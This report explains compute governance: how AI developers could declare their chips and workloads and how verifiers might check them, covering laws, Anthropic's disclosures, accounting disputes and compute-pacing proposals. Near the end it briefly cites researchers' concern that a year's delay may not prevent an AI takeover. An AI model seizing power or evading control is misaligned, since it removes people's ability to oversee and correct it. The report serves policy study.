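# Compute governance through declared workloads: how AI developers could report their computing and have it verified

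## What does it mean to declare computing work and have it checked?

Compute governance is the attempt to oversee artificial intelligence (AI) through the hardware it runs on. In one approach, an AI developer declares which chips it holds and what it ran on them, and an outside party checks whether the declaration is true and complete. This follows the model of arms control, in which states declare their weapons or nuclear material and inspectors check those declarations. Advocates hope this approach could support domestic safety rules and allow rival companies or states to jointly limit AI development without relying on trust.

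### Chips, workloads and units

Modern AI runs on specialised processors. Most are graphics processing units (GPUs), which were first designed for drawing images but also suit the arithmetic of neural networks. Developers connect thousands of them in data centers, which are buildings that house computers and supply them with heavy power and cooling. The largest data center that the research group Epoch AI tracks is Amazon's New Carlisle site, which Anthropic uses. Its computing equipment can draw about 1,037 megawatts, according to Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* (2026). The city of San Diego uses about 800 megawatts on average.

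A workload is one identifiable job on these chips. In a training run, the chips process huge amounts of data to adjust a model's weights, the numbers that determine how the model behaves. In inference, they run the finished model to answer a user's request. Developers also run many experiments that never become products. Epoch AI estimates in *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026) that OpenAI used about half of its computing in 2025 for research and training and the other half for inference.

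Two units measure the work. A FLOP is one floating-point operation, a single addition or multiplication, and measures the size of a job. A chip-hour is one chip occupied for one hour, and measures how much of a company's capacity the job used. Converting between them requires the chip's working speed. An H100, an Nvidia chip commonly used as a reference, might sustain 4 × 10¹⁴ operations a second during training, or 1.44 × 10¹⁸ an hour. At that rate, 10²⁵ FLOP, the amount of training above which the European Union's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model carries systemic risk, takes about 7 million chip-hours, or about three days on 100,000 chips.

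The conversion is approximate. Chips can calculate at different levels of numerical precision, and an 8-bit operation demands much less of the hardware than a 64-bit one, so two honest engineers could report different totals for the same run. Epoch AI expresses every chip as a number of H100s based on its highest 8-bit speed, but acknowledges that the result does not perfectly match performance on real workloads.

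### Why count compute

Data and algorithms also go into an AI model, but anyone who has a copy can easily make another. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (Sastry, Heim and colleagues, 2024) gives four reasons for watching the chips instead. Large clusters need buildings and power that outsiders can detect, a chip's owner can stop others from using it, chips can be counted and have known speeds, and a handful of firms dominate the supply chain. Of the inputs the paper compares, only compute scores high on all four counts; data and algorithms both score low on detectability. Chips also suit declarations because their throughput is finite. Capacity used by one workload is unavailable to any other, so a company's chip-hours have to add up, as money does in a set of accounts. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025), a working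 paper from the research institute RAND, considers accounting for electricity or algorithms but prefers chips, because electricity has too many other uses and algorithms take up hardly any physical space.

Ownership is also concentrated. Amazon, Google, Meta, Microsoft and Oracle held 71% of the AI compute that Epoch AI tracked at the end of 2025, up from 63% in early 2024. But the companies using the chips often don't own them. OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all of theirs, so a useful declaration has to cover rented capacity. The owners' billing records provide a second source of information about it.

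Sastry and colleagues' description of computing power as easy to measure, report and verify is fair for the chips themselves but, so far, too generous for the work done on them. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) found that the EU, the United States and the United Kingdom had all relied on developers' self-reported figures, and that none had an independent technical way to confirm them.

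### Declaring, verifying, enforcing

That finding depends on the difference between declaration, verification and enforcement, which discussions of AI rules often blur. A developer declares its computing work, and a verifier checks the declaration against evidence. Enforcement is what happens to the developer if the declaration is false, or if it is true but shows that the developer broke a rule. Different bodies can do these jobs. In nuclear non-proliferation, states declare their material, and the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) verifies the declarations and refers apparent violations to governments, chiefly through the UN Security Council, for them to act on.

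Each step can exist without the next. The UN Scientific Advisory Board points out in *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025) that self-reporting does not remove the need for outside checks. A successful check does not guarantee a remedy either. In *Toward Trustworthy AI Development* (2020), Brundage, Avin and colleagues warned that people harmed by a false claim may lack the power to get it corrected. Some devices would combine verification and enforcement, such as a chip that blocks forbidden workloads. Baker and colleagues urge caution with such tools, for instance by requiring several parties to approve any enforcement action.

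A developer can also refuse to let the verifier in. Baker and colleagues suggest treating refusal as presumptive evidence of a violation, as governments do when their nuclear inspectors are refused entry. They also suggest that the agreement make refusal a separate offence.

### Four checks on one company

Baker and colleagues also supply the framework that much later work uses. They ask developers and chip owners for two kinds of declaration, one about ownership of chips and one about use. The use declaration is far more sensitive, since it would include model weights, training data and code. They confine the scheme to large-scale computing, which they define as thousands of high-end chips running for several months, because policing anything smaller would mean intruding on ordinary computers. Within that scope they divide verification into four checks:

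1. The declared uses are accurate.
2. The declared uses obey the rules.
3. The known data centers hide no other use.
4. No hidden data centers exist.

Larkfield is an invented developer with 100,000 H100s in two data centers. That many chips on one site would have matched the world's largest AI data center in September 2024, according to Epoch AI's records, but they are only about a seventeenth of what OpenAI was using at the end of 2025. Over a 90-day quarter, Larkfield has 216 million chip-hours. It declares 80 million for training a new model, 50 million for experiments, 70 million for inference and 16 million when chips were idle or under repair.

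To check accuracy, the verifier tests whether those 80 million chip-hours produced the model Larkfield declared, from the code and data it declared. Larkfield might have declared a harmless run in place of a forbidden one. The main test is recomputation, which means running a sample of the work again. The verifier also needs to check the declared inference, experiments and any ordinary scientific computing in the same way.

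Checking whether a developer's declarations are true is separate from checking whether it followed the rules, because an honest developer can still break them. Suppose a rule requires that any model trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP be tested, before release, for whether it can help with biological weapons. Larkfield's run used about 1.2 × 10²⁶ FLOP, so the rule applies. If Larkfield truthfully declares the run and its customers' use of the model but has no test result to show, the verifier has found a violation even though the declarations were true. The value of this check depends on the quality of the test, and Baker and colleagues leave the writing of sound rules as an unsolved problem.

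The verifier also has to check the 16 million chip-hours logged as idle. If those chips had been training at full speed, they could have done about 2.3 × 10²⁵ operations, more than twice the EU's threshold. The verifier can't confirm that they were idle from Larkfield's own log, so it needs evidence from another source, such as the power the chips drew or the traffic on their network cables.

Even a perfect account of two data centers is of little use if Larkfield can use another 20,000 chips elsewhere. Those chips would provide 43 million chip-hours in the same quarter, more than half as many as the declared training run. Baker and colleagues look for hidden clusters inside known buildings and on separate sites, and they count scattered chips under one controller as a single cluster. The information Larkfield provides about its declared sites will not reveal hidden clusters.

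If all four statements hold, Larkfield has made no large-scale use of its chips that breaks the rules. In practice, each holds only with some probability, and a developer that wants to cheat will choose the check it is most likely to escape. Suppose three of the checks would each catch a violation nine times in ten, but the search for hidden data centers succeeds only three times in ten. The whole scheme would then catch such a developer about three times in ten, and improving recomputation would barely raise that figure. Small violations can also add up. A developer might do half of a forbidden run in idle hours and half at a hidden site, with each half below the verifier's threshold. Baker and colleagues suggest leaving a margin, for example by setting the threshold for each check at half that of the overall rule.

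### Who does the checking

Several kinds of verifier could run these checks on Larkfield. An auditor could do it under contract, as accountants do with a company's books. A rival company might also want to, and Brundage and colleagues describe a developer asking whether it could confirm that its competitors were not cutting corners. A government could check companies on its own soil, or another government's companies under a treaty. Under a treaty, a government may itself have to prove compliance and make its companies comply. An international body could also receive the declarations. The UN Scientific Advisory Board describes a version in which developers notify their government or such a body before training a highly capable model, and cloud companies confirm the notice before they release the chips. The board also notes that it is difficult to find a third party that everyone trusts.

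The design faces three demands, whoever does the checking. The developer wants its weights, code and customers' data kept confidential. Both sides want a result that depends little on trusting each other. The scheme also needs to be enforceable, so a false declaration must have a real chance of being exposed and must bring a penalty when it is.

Checking a developer's computing work while keeping it confidential is hard when the parties don't trust each other. If a rival company wanted to confirm Larkfield's training run by repeating part of it on its own machines, it would need Larkfield's code and data, which are some of Larkfield's most valuable property. If Larkfield instead repeated the run on its own machines and reported the outcome, its secrets would be safe, but the rival would have to trust the report. The UN Scientific Advisory Board calls this problem the "transparency-security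 tradeoff" and considers it most acute where even a data center's location or capacity could reveal strategic information.

### Commitments

A cryptographic commitment eases part of that conflict. It relies on a hash function, which turns any file into a short string of fixed length (64 characters in the widely used SHA-256 standard). The same file always gives the same string, and nobody knows a practical way to construct a different file that gives that string.

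Suppose Larkfield finishes a job on 9 March and logs it as "job 4117, 2,048 chips, 1–9 March, training". It adds a long random number to the line, hashes the two together and sends the verifier the hash that day. The verifier learns nothing about the job from the hash. In June, the verifier asks to see job 4117. Larkfield hands over the line and the random number, the verifier hashes them, and the result matches the hash from March. If Larkfield had changed 2,048 to 1,024 in the meantime, the hashes would not match. Log lines are short and regular, so without the random number, the verifier could discover the job's details by hashing every plausible line until one matched.

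A commitment prevents a developer from changing a record later, but it does not guarantee that the record is true. Larkfield could have written a false line on 9 March. However, it would have had to do so before it knew which jobs the verifier would pick, and it cannot revise the lines that later draw attention.

Cankaya, Kryś and colleagues (2026), in *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors*, propose that devices on a data center's cables hash all traffic entering or leaving it. The verifier could later demand the records behind a random selection of hashes. If a fraction p of the records is false, and a false record always fails when challenged, then k challenges expose at least one with probability 1 − (1 − p)ᵏ. With one record in a thousand false, 3,200 challenges succeed 96% of the time, regardless of the total number of records. Random sampling is less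 effective against rare, large lies. A single false record among a million would escape 3,200 challenges more than 99% of the time, even if that record covered a whole training run. Sampling would therefore work better if each record covered an equal number of chip-hours.

### From 2020 to 2026

The field is young, and its usual starting point is a 2020 report by Brundage and colleagues. The report grew out of an April 2019 workshop and asked how developers could make "verifiable claims", statements precise enough for evidence to count for or against them. Brundage and colleagues noted that an auditor who found more computing power than a project had reported might uncover unreported work, but they left open who should see such reports. In 2024 Sastry and colleagues made the wider case for governing compute. Cankaya and colleagues credit three works with laying out the research agenda since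 then: Scher and Thiergart's *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), a 2025 report by Harack and colleagues, and the RAND paper by Baker and colleagues. In May 2026 more than 100 researchers and engineers met to compare methods, according to *AViD Workshop 2026* (2026) by the research group FAR.AI. On 28 July leading figures from the major AI developers asked the US government to support tools for pacing, which means deliberately delaying the arrival of AI of a given capability; more than 1,200 employees of those companies had signed the request, as Nolan (2026) reported in *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*. Hardware trials had begun by then. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China* describes the engineering firm's own pilot of recomputation on a rack of Nvidia chips, and a testbed at the startup Lucid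 Computing that a government-funded team tries to defeat. In November Lifland (2026), in *Verified Compute Allocation Disclosures as a Foundational Governance Tool*, proposed that companies regularly report how they divide their compute and let auditors check the reports. The same month Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, measured the electric current feeding a GPU and trained a detector only on permitted work. In a dataset of 23.4 hours of recordings, the detector flagged at least 99.9% of the time windows that contained prohibited training, even under five methods of disguise.

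## What do AI companies already declare, and does anyone check it?

AI companies declare little about their computing, and hardly anyone checks what they do declare. No American or European law makes a developer account for all its chips and everything it ran on them. The laws mostly use compute to decide which developers must follow safety rules. A developer is covered once a model's training passes a set number of operations, and most of the reports it then owes are also about safety. The most detailed figures on how a developer divides its compute come from Anthropic, the maker of the Claude models, which released some of them voluntarily and others because it was about to sell shares.

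### A lapsed American rule

Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, came closest of any rule to requiring a declaration of chips, but it lasted less than fifteen months. It relied on the Defense Production Act, a Cold War law on industrial supply, to require reports to the Department of Commerce. Under Section 4.2, companies that used, or intended to use, more than 10²⁶ operations to train a model had to report those activities, their protections against theft, who held the weights and how the model performed in safety tests. Anyone who held a large computing cluster had to report its existence, location and total computing power.

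The cluster reports would have shown the government where the country's largest AI sites were, but not what ran there. A cluster had to be reported if its machines sat in one data center, on a network faster than 100 gigabits a second, with a theoretical maximum of at least 10²⁰ operations a second for training AI. That threshold was ambiguous because a chip's maximum speed depends on the numerical precision it uses. Suppose Larkfield keeps 60,000 of its 100,000 H100s at its bigger site. At 16-bit precision an H100 peaks at about 10¹⁵ operations a second, so the site reaches 6 × 10¹⁹ and Larkfield owes no report. At 8-bit precision the same chips run twice as fast, so the site reaches 1.2 × 10²⁰ and Larkfield must report it.

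The order did not set up inspections, so the department would have relied on the companies' own statements. In September 2024 the department's Bureau of Industry and Security proposed collecting the reports every quarter. The bureau never issued a final rule, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025.

### The European Union

The main compute declaration now in force is required by Article 52 of the EU's AI Act. A developer must notify the European Commission within two weeks of its general-purpose model passing the 10²⁵ FLOP threshold, or of learning that it will. According to the Act's recitals, the explanatory notes at its front, developers can often know in advance because they reserve computing well before a large training run begins.

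Article 53 also requires developers to keep technical documentation. Under Annex XI, this includes the computing resources used for training (the Act's example is the number of floating-point operations), the training time and the model's known or estimated energy consumption. Developers must provide the documentation to the Commission's AI Office or a national authority on request. Businesses that build products on the model receive a different set of documents, and Annex XII, which lists their contents, does not include compute. The Act does not require anyone to publish the compute figure.

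These requirements apply to individual models. If Larkfield trains one large model and uses another 50 million chip-hours on failed experiments, it must report a compute figure for the model to the AI Office but nothing about the experiments. It also doesn't have to list its chips or data centers.

The Commission can demand documents, and under Article 92 it can evaluate a model itself or appoint independent experts to do so, with access to the model or its source code. Such an evaluation can reveal what a model can do, but not reliably how much compute was used to train it, because developers can reach the same ability with very different amounts of compute. The Commission's guidelines of July 2025 accept any method of estimating training compute that the developer judges accurate to within 30%. That margin is realistic given how hard compute is to measure, but for a model declared at 10²⁶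 FLOP it equals three times the amount that triggers the duty.

### California, New York and Illinois

California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, applies to models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. Its heaviest requirements apply to developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue. A developer has to work out its training compute to know whether the law applies, but it does not have to report the result to anyone.

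The required disclosures are about safety. A large developer must publish a framework describing how it assesses and limits catastrophic risks, and a shorter report when it releases a new model. It must also send the state's Office of Emergency Services summaries of its risk assessments for internal use of its models, and it must report critical safety incidents within 15 days. These documents do not reveal how many chips the company has or what it used them for last quarter. The law requires no outside audit, but the state's Attorney General can sue over violations, including false statements about catastrophic risk.

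New York's RAISE Act, which takes effect on 1 January 2027, is similar. It also covers developers with more than $500 million in revenue, who must publish safety frameworks and report critical incidents within 72 hours, according to *New York RAISE Act* (2026) by the trade publication The Paypers. The state has already opened registration, which will help the regulator identify large developers but won't provide a record of their workloads.

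Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require annual independent audits of large frontier developers, starting in 2028, as the law firm Morrison Foerster explains in *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026). These audits could naturally include compute, but an auditor who compares a company's conduct with its safety framework has a reason to examine the chip records only if the framework contains a commitment that depends on them. For example, if a developer promised to repeat its safety tests every time training compute doubled, the auditor would need the compute figures to tell whether the tests were done on time.

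### The White House Accord

Federal oversight in 2026 has taken the form of voluntary agreements. On 29 September, Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and SpaceX signed an accord with President Trump covering internal controls, audits and board oversight (Mascellino, 2026, *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*). *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (The Straits Times, 2026) reports that the companies also agreed to protections against unintended access to systems, and that Trump planned a ten-person board to oversee AI safety.

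The accord had no deadlines until December. The companies have now agreed to form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls, all by 31 December 2026. By 31 January 2027 they are to have minimum internal standards for those controls, and they aim to have convened an independent board committee to review compliance. Stan (2026) lists these pledges in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’* and notes that they remain voluntary and that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work.

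None of these five published commitments mentions compute, so a company can meet them without having its auditor count chips, confirm the size of a training run or look for undeclared work. A company could still ask the auditor to make these checks, and the standards due in January could cover compute records, though the commitments don't require them to.

An audit of compute would also be harder because Amazon, Microsoft and Oracle, three of the five companies that own most of the AI compute Epoch AI tracks, have not signed the accord. An auditor checking what compute OpenAI or Anthropic used would want billing records from the chips' owners, but the accord does not commit cloud companies that haven't signed it to provide them.

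An agreement from August, in which leading AI companies accepted a voluntary framework for government review of frontier models, is harder to judge. Fortune (2026) reported that the administration does not plan to publish the framework and has kept its thresholds private. The thresholds may well refer to training compute, as earlier rules did, but outsiders cannot find out, including smaller developers who might one day cross them.

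### What Anthropic has published

On 17 September 2026 Anthropic released three measurements in *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs*: how much of its research and development (R&D) is done by AI systems, how well it oversees AI agents, and how it allocates compute. Days earlier its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had called on the leading developers to coordinate a slowdown. Anthropic justified the compute measurement by calling compute "among the most verifiable inputs to the AI R&D process", in a passage quoted by Wheatley (2026) in *Anthropic details practical metrics to help monitor the speed of AI development*.

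Anthropic estimated that safety work used about 6% of its AI R&D compute from 13 to 20 July, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Estimated Safety Work Used 6% of AI Research Compute in July* (2026). EconoTimes interprets a second company estimate, 12%, as the share used for AI-driven R&D. Both figures cover only one week, which is a short sample because a large training run can occupy most of a company's research chips for months and then stop.

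Anthropic plans to embed evaluators from several outside organisations, give them access comparable to that of its internal risk teams, and have them monitor metrics like these. *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), by the evaluation group METR, shows how such access might work. It examined how far AI was speeding up the company's research, a question close to the first of the three measurements. Anthropic let METR see confidential evidence, then redacted most of what METR had found most informative, saying that it could help other developers go faster. METR had kept the right to disclose that there were redactions and whether its findings depended on them. Readers therefore know roughly how much they are missing, but have to trust METR's judgement. METR found that much of the redacted evidence could be interpreted in several ways.

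The second set of figures comes from Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), filed on 26 October, in which the company had to disclose its finances to investors before going public. Anthropic spent $8.945 billion on compute and infrastructure in the first half of 2026, against revenue of $16.286 billion, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Filing Shows $8.945 Billion in Compute and Infrastructure Expense* (2026). Downing's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D* (2026) reports that, by the company's estimate, most of the compute money went to R&D and less than a third to serving customers.

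Together, the two disclosures allow a rough estimate of how much of Anthropic's compute went to safety work. If R&D took between half and all of the company's compute, safety work, at 6% of R&D, took between 3% and 6% of the total. This assumes that one week in July resembled the preceding six months, and that a dollar bought the same amount of computing everywhere in the company.

The second assumption is doubtful. Strauss and O'Reilly (2026), in *Anthropic Needs to Disclose Its Tokenomics Before Its IPO*, report that compute costs rose 64% from the first quarter to the second and 77% from the second to the third. Applying those rates to the half-year total gives quarterly costs of about $3.4 billion, $5.6 billion and $9.8 billion. The last figure agrees with the "nearly $10 billion" that Josh You gives for the third quarter in *Anthropic’s compute spending is increasing by 4x per year*.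 But about $5 billion of that quarter's spending went to short-term capacity, at prices well above those in Anthropic's long-term contracts, so half the money bought considerably less than half the chip-hours. If the short-term capacity mainly served customers, their share of the spending would overstate their share of the chips.

Accounting rules also make the picture less clear, because a company's books can show two identical clusters differently depending on how it pays for them. Anthropic used to buy computing as a service and record the cost as capacity became available. It now increasingly leases equipment directly, including $161 billion of five-year leases with the chip company Broadcom, and accountants treat such leases more like investments.

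Strauss and O'Reilly also point out that the filing omits how much of Anthropic's contracted capacity suppliers have delivered, how much is in use, and how many tokens (the small pieces of text that models process) the company handled for customers. They want the US Securities and Exchange Commission to require standard figures from AI companies, as it already requires oil and gas producers to report what they extract and what each barrel costs them. Their concern is for investors, but delivered capacity and capacity in use are also the first two numbers that a verifier of compute would want. Unlike the 2025 accounts, the filing's 2026 results are unaudited. But a company that misstates its costs to investors faces liability under securities law, so the filing is stronger evidence than a blog post.

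### OpenAI, Google and Meta

The other large developers have left outsiders to estimate most of this. OpenAI has released yearly figures for the power capacity of its data centers, and Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026) explains how Epoch AI converts them into computing capacity. It estimates that OpenAI had about 1.7 million H100-equivalents at the end of 2025, or 10% to 15% of the world's operational AI compute. Outsiders can use power capacity to estimate the most chips a company could run at once, but not what the chips are used for.

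Google's and Meta's computing for AI development is harder to estimate because both companies also use AI chips for advertising, search and other products, and Google rents chips to customers. Epoch AI estimates that Google DeepMind, Google's AI laboratory, has between 1 million and 2.5 million H100-equivalents of compute available, and says the range is wide because Google's internal allocation is unknown. In its comparison of company spending, Epoch AI could separate R&D compute from other compute for only three developers: Anthropic and the Chinese companies MiniMax and Z.ai.

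Figures for individual models are even scarcer. Ritchie (2026) reports in *AI leaders say they want to be transparent* that none of the companies behind the recent leading models has published how much compute it used to train them. Outside researchers cannot give even a crude estimate for most of those released in the past year, and the estimates they can give may be off by a factor of 30. A model estimated at 3 × 10²⁵ FLOP could therefore have taken anywhere from 10²⁴ to 9 × 10²⁶, a range that starts well below the EU's threshold and ends well above California's. Ritchie points out that the companies know the true numbers, since they need them for regulators, and could publish them immediately.

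### Why honest totals differ

Publishing compute figures would help less than it seems if each company counted differently. The first disagreement is over which computing to count toward a model. A company could include or leave out the computing used for failed training runs, for generating synthetic data (text written by existing models to train another), and for training the stronger "teacher" model whose outputs a new model learns from in distillation.

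In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) propose as their first principle that a developer should count all the computing it used to develop a model, including work on abandoned versions. They contrast this with guidelines from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, which would count only the end-to-end training run and leave out discarded branches. They argue that the narrower rule would let a developer move much of a project into activities that don't count.

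The difference can decide whether a law applies. Suppose Larkfield develops another model next year, and every activity runs at the speed assumed earlier for an H100, 1.44 × 10¹⁸ operations per hour.

| Activity | Chip-hours | Narrow count | Broad count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 55 million | Yes | Yes |
| Abandoned attempt | 10 million | No | Yes |
| Training the teacher model | 25 million | No | Yes |
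| Generating synthetic data | 8 million | No | Yes |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 2 million | No | No |
| **Total FLOP** | | **7.9 × 10²⁵** | **1.4 × 10²⁶** |

The narrow total is below California's 10²⁶ threshold, and the broad total is well above it. California's definition covers the original training run and later modifications such as fine-tuning, which is further training on a narrower set of data. It does not mention synthetic data, teacher models or failed attempts, so Larkfield could report the lower number in good faith. The EU's recitals do list synthetic data generation, and adding only that brings the total to 9.1 × 10²⁵. The project therefore has at least three defensible totals.

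The best-known real example is the Chinese developer DeepSeek's statement that the direct cost of training its V3 model was under $6 million. Casper and colleagues call this figure misleadingly low because it omits the cost of R1, the teacher model. DeepSeek stated in its technical report that the figure covered only the official training run and excluded earlier research and experiments. The figure was accurate for what it covered, but became misleading when people compared it with other companies' total budgets.

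Casper and colleagues would deliberately exclude models and data that a developer obtained free from others, because their history is often untraceable and everyone else can have them too. They suggest still counting anything the same developer released within, say, the previous six months, since a company could otherwise publish a half-finished model and restart the count from zero. They would also exempt work done only to reduce risks to society, like the tests in Larkfield's table, so that this work does not push a developer over a threshold. The safety exemption is easy to abuse because much safety work also makes a model more useful, and they would have developers justify each exemption in terms an auditor could examine.

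That exemption makes sense for a threshold but not for a full account of a company's chips. The 2 million chip-hours of testing used real capacity, and if Larkfield left them out, a verifier adding up its hours would find a gap and could not tell testing from undeclared training. Another of the seven principles may solve this by requiring an itemised report that explains every estimate and exemption. California and the Commission could then each apply their own definition to the same record. The principles would not settle every case. Basic research that later benefits several models does not belong to any one of them, and Casper and colleagues expect some ambiguity like this under any standard.

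## What would a full account of a company's computing contain, and how would an auditor check it?

A full account would list every job a company ran on its chips, sort the jobs by purpose, and give the share of computing that went to each purpose. The most detailed plan for one is the verified compute allocation disclosure (VCAD), which Lifland proposed on 10 November 2026 as a first step towards pacing AI. A week later, Dean and Larsen (2026) set out how a company could produce one in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*. All three write for the AI Futures Project, a group that forecasts AI progress, and they worked fast. In the blog version of the paper, Larsen and Dean (2026) say they are not very confident in any particular detail.

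The itemised report that Casper and colleagues recommend covers the development of one model, whereas a VCAD would cover the whole company, including failed experiments, customer traffic and idle chips.

### Logging every job

Under the plan, a company keeps a database with one entry for each workload. Every entry gives the chip type, time window and chip-hours. The remaining fields depend on the kind of work.

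| Kind of work | Owner | Other fields |
|---|---|---|
| Research and development (R&D) | Employee | Code and datasets; links to any jobs or AI agents it started, and to the agent that started it |
| Serving customers | Customer's account | Model; number of tokens; text of the exchange, where the contract allows; whether it feeds into training |
| Internal use of models | Internal account | The same, plus links to any R&D jobs it launched |
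| Monitoring for misuse | Employee | Model; number of tokens; text, where the contract allows; link to the workload under watch |

The links matter because AI agents now start many jobs themselves. If a Larkfield engineer sets an agent to work and it launches forty experiments overnight, the log has to link each experiment to the agent and the agent to the engineer, so that an auditor knows whom to ask about them.

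Separating internal from external use of models can change the totals for each category a good deal. Larkfield's quarterly declaration listed 216 million chip-hours, including 130 million (60%) for training and experiments and 70 million for inference, but it did not divide the inference hours between internal and external use. If 20 million of those hours went to Larkfield's own coding agents, which were writing research software, they should be counted as research, raising its share to 69%.

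The text field would be incomplete because some business customers have "zero data retention" contracts, under which the developer keeps no copy of their exchanges. For these customers, the log would record how many tokens the model processed but not the text, so an auditor could not read the exchanges to confirm that the customers were genuine. A rule that pushed companies to move chips from research to serving customers would widen this gap.

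### Unlike chips and idle time

A large developer may run several generations of Nvidia chips alongside Google's TPUs and Amazon's Trainium chips, so it has to convert them all to one unit, such as the H100-equivalent. The conversion ratio it chooses can change the result even when the log is perfect. Suppose a company serves customers on 90,000 H100s and does research on 30,000 newer chips. Research takes 40% of its compute if each newer chip counts as two H100s, and 50% if each counts as three. Both ratios could be defensible, because a chip's advantage depends on the numerical precision and the job. Dean and Larsen would have companies publish their ratios, which would at least let outsiders redo the calculation. A regulator could go further and set one table of ratios for all companies.

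Idle compute includes spare machines kept ready in case others fail, machines under repair and new racks that have not yet started work. Estimating it by subtracting the logged jobs from total capacity is easy but would be a mistake in an audited account, because any job missing from the log would be counted as idle time and the totals would still add up.

### An example disclosure

Dean and Larsen illustrate the result with an imaginary company before and after it moves compute away from capabilities research (work that makes models more capable).

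| Use | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Capabilities R&D | 64% | 19% |
| Customer use that feeds into training | 2% | 1% |
| Other customer use | 19% | 51% |
| Safeguard classifiers (models that watch for misuse) | 4% | 11% |
| Non-capabilities R&D | 4% | 11% |
| Idle | 7% | 7% |

Customer use that feeds into training has its own line because it helps to build the next model. Dean and Larsen describe it as a subset of customer use, but the first column adds up to 100% only if the 2% is separate from the 19%. They count it towards capabilities, which brings the capabilities total to 66% before the change and 20% after. The 4% for non-capabilities research is realistic because it is about 6% of all R&D compute, the same proportion that Anthropic reported for safety work in one week of July.

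The change frees 46 points. Customers get 32, and classifiers and non-capabilities research get 7 each. The chips stay as busy as before and most of the freed capacity can earn money, which makes this easier to ask of a company than switching chips off. The company would still have to find buyers. For Larkfield, 32 points is 69 million chip-hours a quarter, about as much as all the inference it now runs.

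Larsen and Dean estimate that a slightly tighter rule, capping capabilities R&D at 15% of a company's computing from January 2027, would delay the intelligence explosion by about a year. By "intelligence explosion" they mean a period in which AI systems do the research that produces better AI systems, which speeds up progress. A rough check gives a similar answer. The cap limits research's share of computing but lets the total grow, and Josh You estimates that Anthropic's compute spending grows fourfold a year. If a company's chips multiplied at that rate, cutting research from 66% of the total to 15% would delay the growth of research computing by about 13 months, the time needed to make up a 4.4-fold cut. The check leaves out everything else that drives research, above all the ability of the AI systems doing it, and spending overstates growth in chips when prices rise. Larsen and Dean think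 a year is probably too short to prevent an AI takeover, and they want governments to use it to put something more durable in place.

### Capabilities or safety?

These percentages depend on what counts as capabilities compute, which nobody has defined precisely. Dean and Larsen include any compute that has a positive effect on capabilities, even if it also makes models safer. Training stronger models clearly counts, as do experiments to improve algorithms, generating and filtering data, and internal inference that supports any of these. Dean and Larsen concede that a crisp definition is hard and that there are many edge cases.

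Suppose Larkfield uses 2 million chip-hours to teach a model to admit when it does not know something. The model then gives fewer false medical answers, which makes it safer, but it also becomes a better product and a more reliable research assistant. Under Dean and Larsen's rule, the whole project counts as capabilities.

Westover and Sheffield (2026), in *How should we define "capabilities activities" for the purpose of pacing?*, look for a definition under which cutting capabilities compute slows progress even if companies rename or reshape their work to escape the cut, and on which reasonable experts would mostly agree. They note that simply counting everything an AI company does as capabilities would meet these requirements, but they prefer a narrower definition for two reasons. Companies could use the compute outside the cap to improve safety, and serving customers spreads power beyond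 the company and lets outsiders learn what the models can do.

The proposal would classify doubtful cases as capabilities research, on the grounds that counting some innocent work against the cap is much less harmful than letting real capabilities research escape it. It also excludes activities that use little compute. If disputes still proved too hard to settle, it might drop the exemptions for narrow safety work, narrow product development or both.

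That leaning makes evasion harder, but it also hinders safety research. A team whose safety method also makes the model more useful has to compete with the main training run for hours under the cap, and it will often lose. Yet companies are most likely to adopt safety methods that improve the product. Casper and colleagues, who wrote with thresholds in mind, tried to avoid discouraging responsible risk management in this way. A strict cap does discourage it somewhat, but it sets a boundary that is harder to abuse.

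### Publishing safety work instead of classifying it

*How to pace the US frontier*, an earlier plan from the AI Futures Project (August 2026), mostly avoids having to draw the boundary. Companies would have to devote at least a set share of their compute, for example 70%, to outside customers and at least another share, for example 25%, to safety research that they publish. A company could also meet the safety minimum by donating compute to outside nonprofits. Auditors would check that the company had released its code and results, and would not need to decide whether a project was about safety.

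A company could do capabilities research with this compute, but it would have little financial reason to, because it would pay the whole cost and then hand the findings to its competitors. Outsiders could also spot a flagrant case.

Publication also has drawbacks. Safety researchers often get the most relevant results by working on the company's newest models with its production code. If they have to publish that code, the company will keep them away from it, and they will study a system less like the real one. Some safety work is also dangerous to publish in full, such as tests of whether a model can help with biological weapons.

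The AI Futures Project suggests starting with a minimum of about 5%, low enough that using all of it for capabilities would do no great harm. Companies would publish all results and all code, except for code that everyone had agreed in advance to withhold, such as code that would reveal a model's architecture. Researchers could ask the auditors for further redactions case by case. The auditors would see the full records and make sure that any advance in capabilities was made public. If the arrangement produced safety research without much capabilities progress, the minimum could rise towards 25%.

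This makes the classification problem smaller. Auditors would still have to judge each request for redaction, but these would be a handful of exceptions rather than every project in the company, and other researchers could check the rest. The AI Futures Project also considers a private version competitive. In that version, auditors would confirm that the work was about safety and estimate how much it could improve the company's main models, which would bring back most of the classification problem.

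### What the auditor does

Dean and Larsen suggest a public report perhaps every two weeks. It would give the allocation and the method behind it, the conversion ratios, any discrepancies the auditor could not resolve, and an estimate of the error. It would also describe a sample of perhaps 30 non-capabilities projects, drawn at random in proportion to the compute they used. A project that used a tenth of that category's chip-hours would have a 96% chance of appearing at least once in 30 draws.

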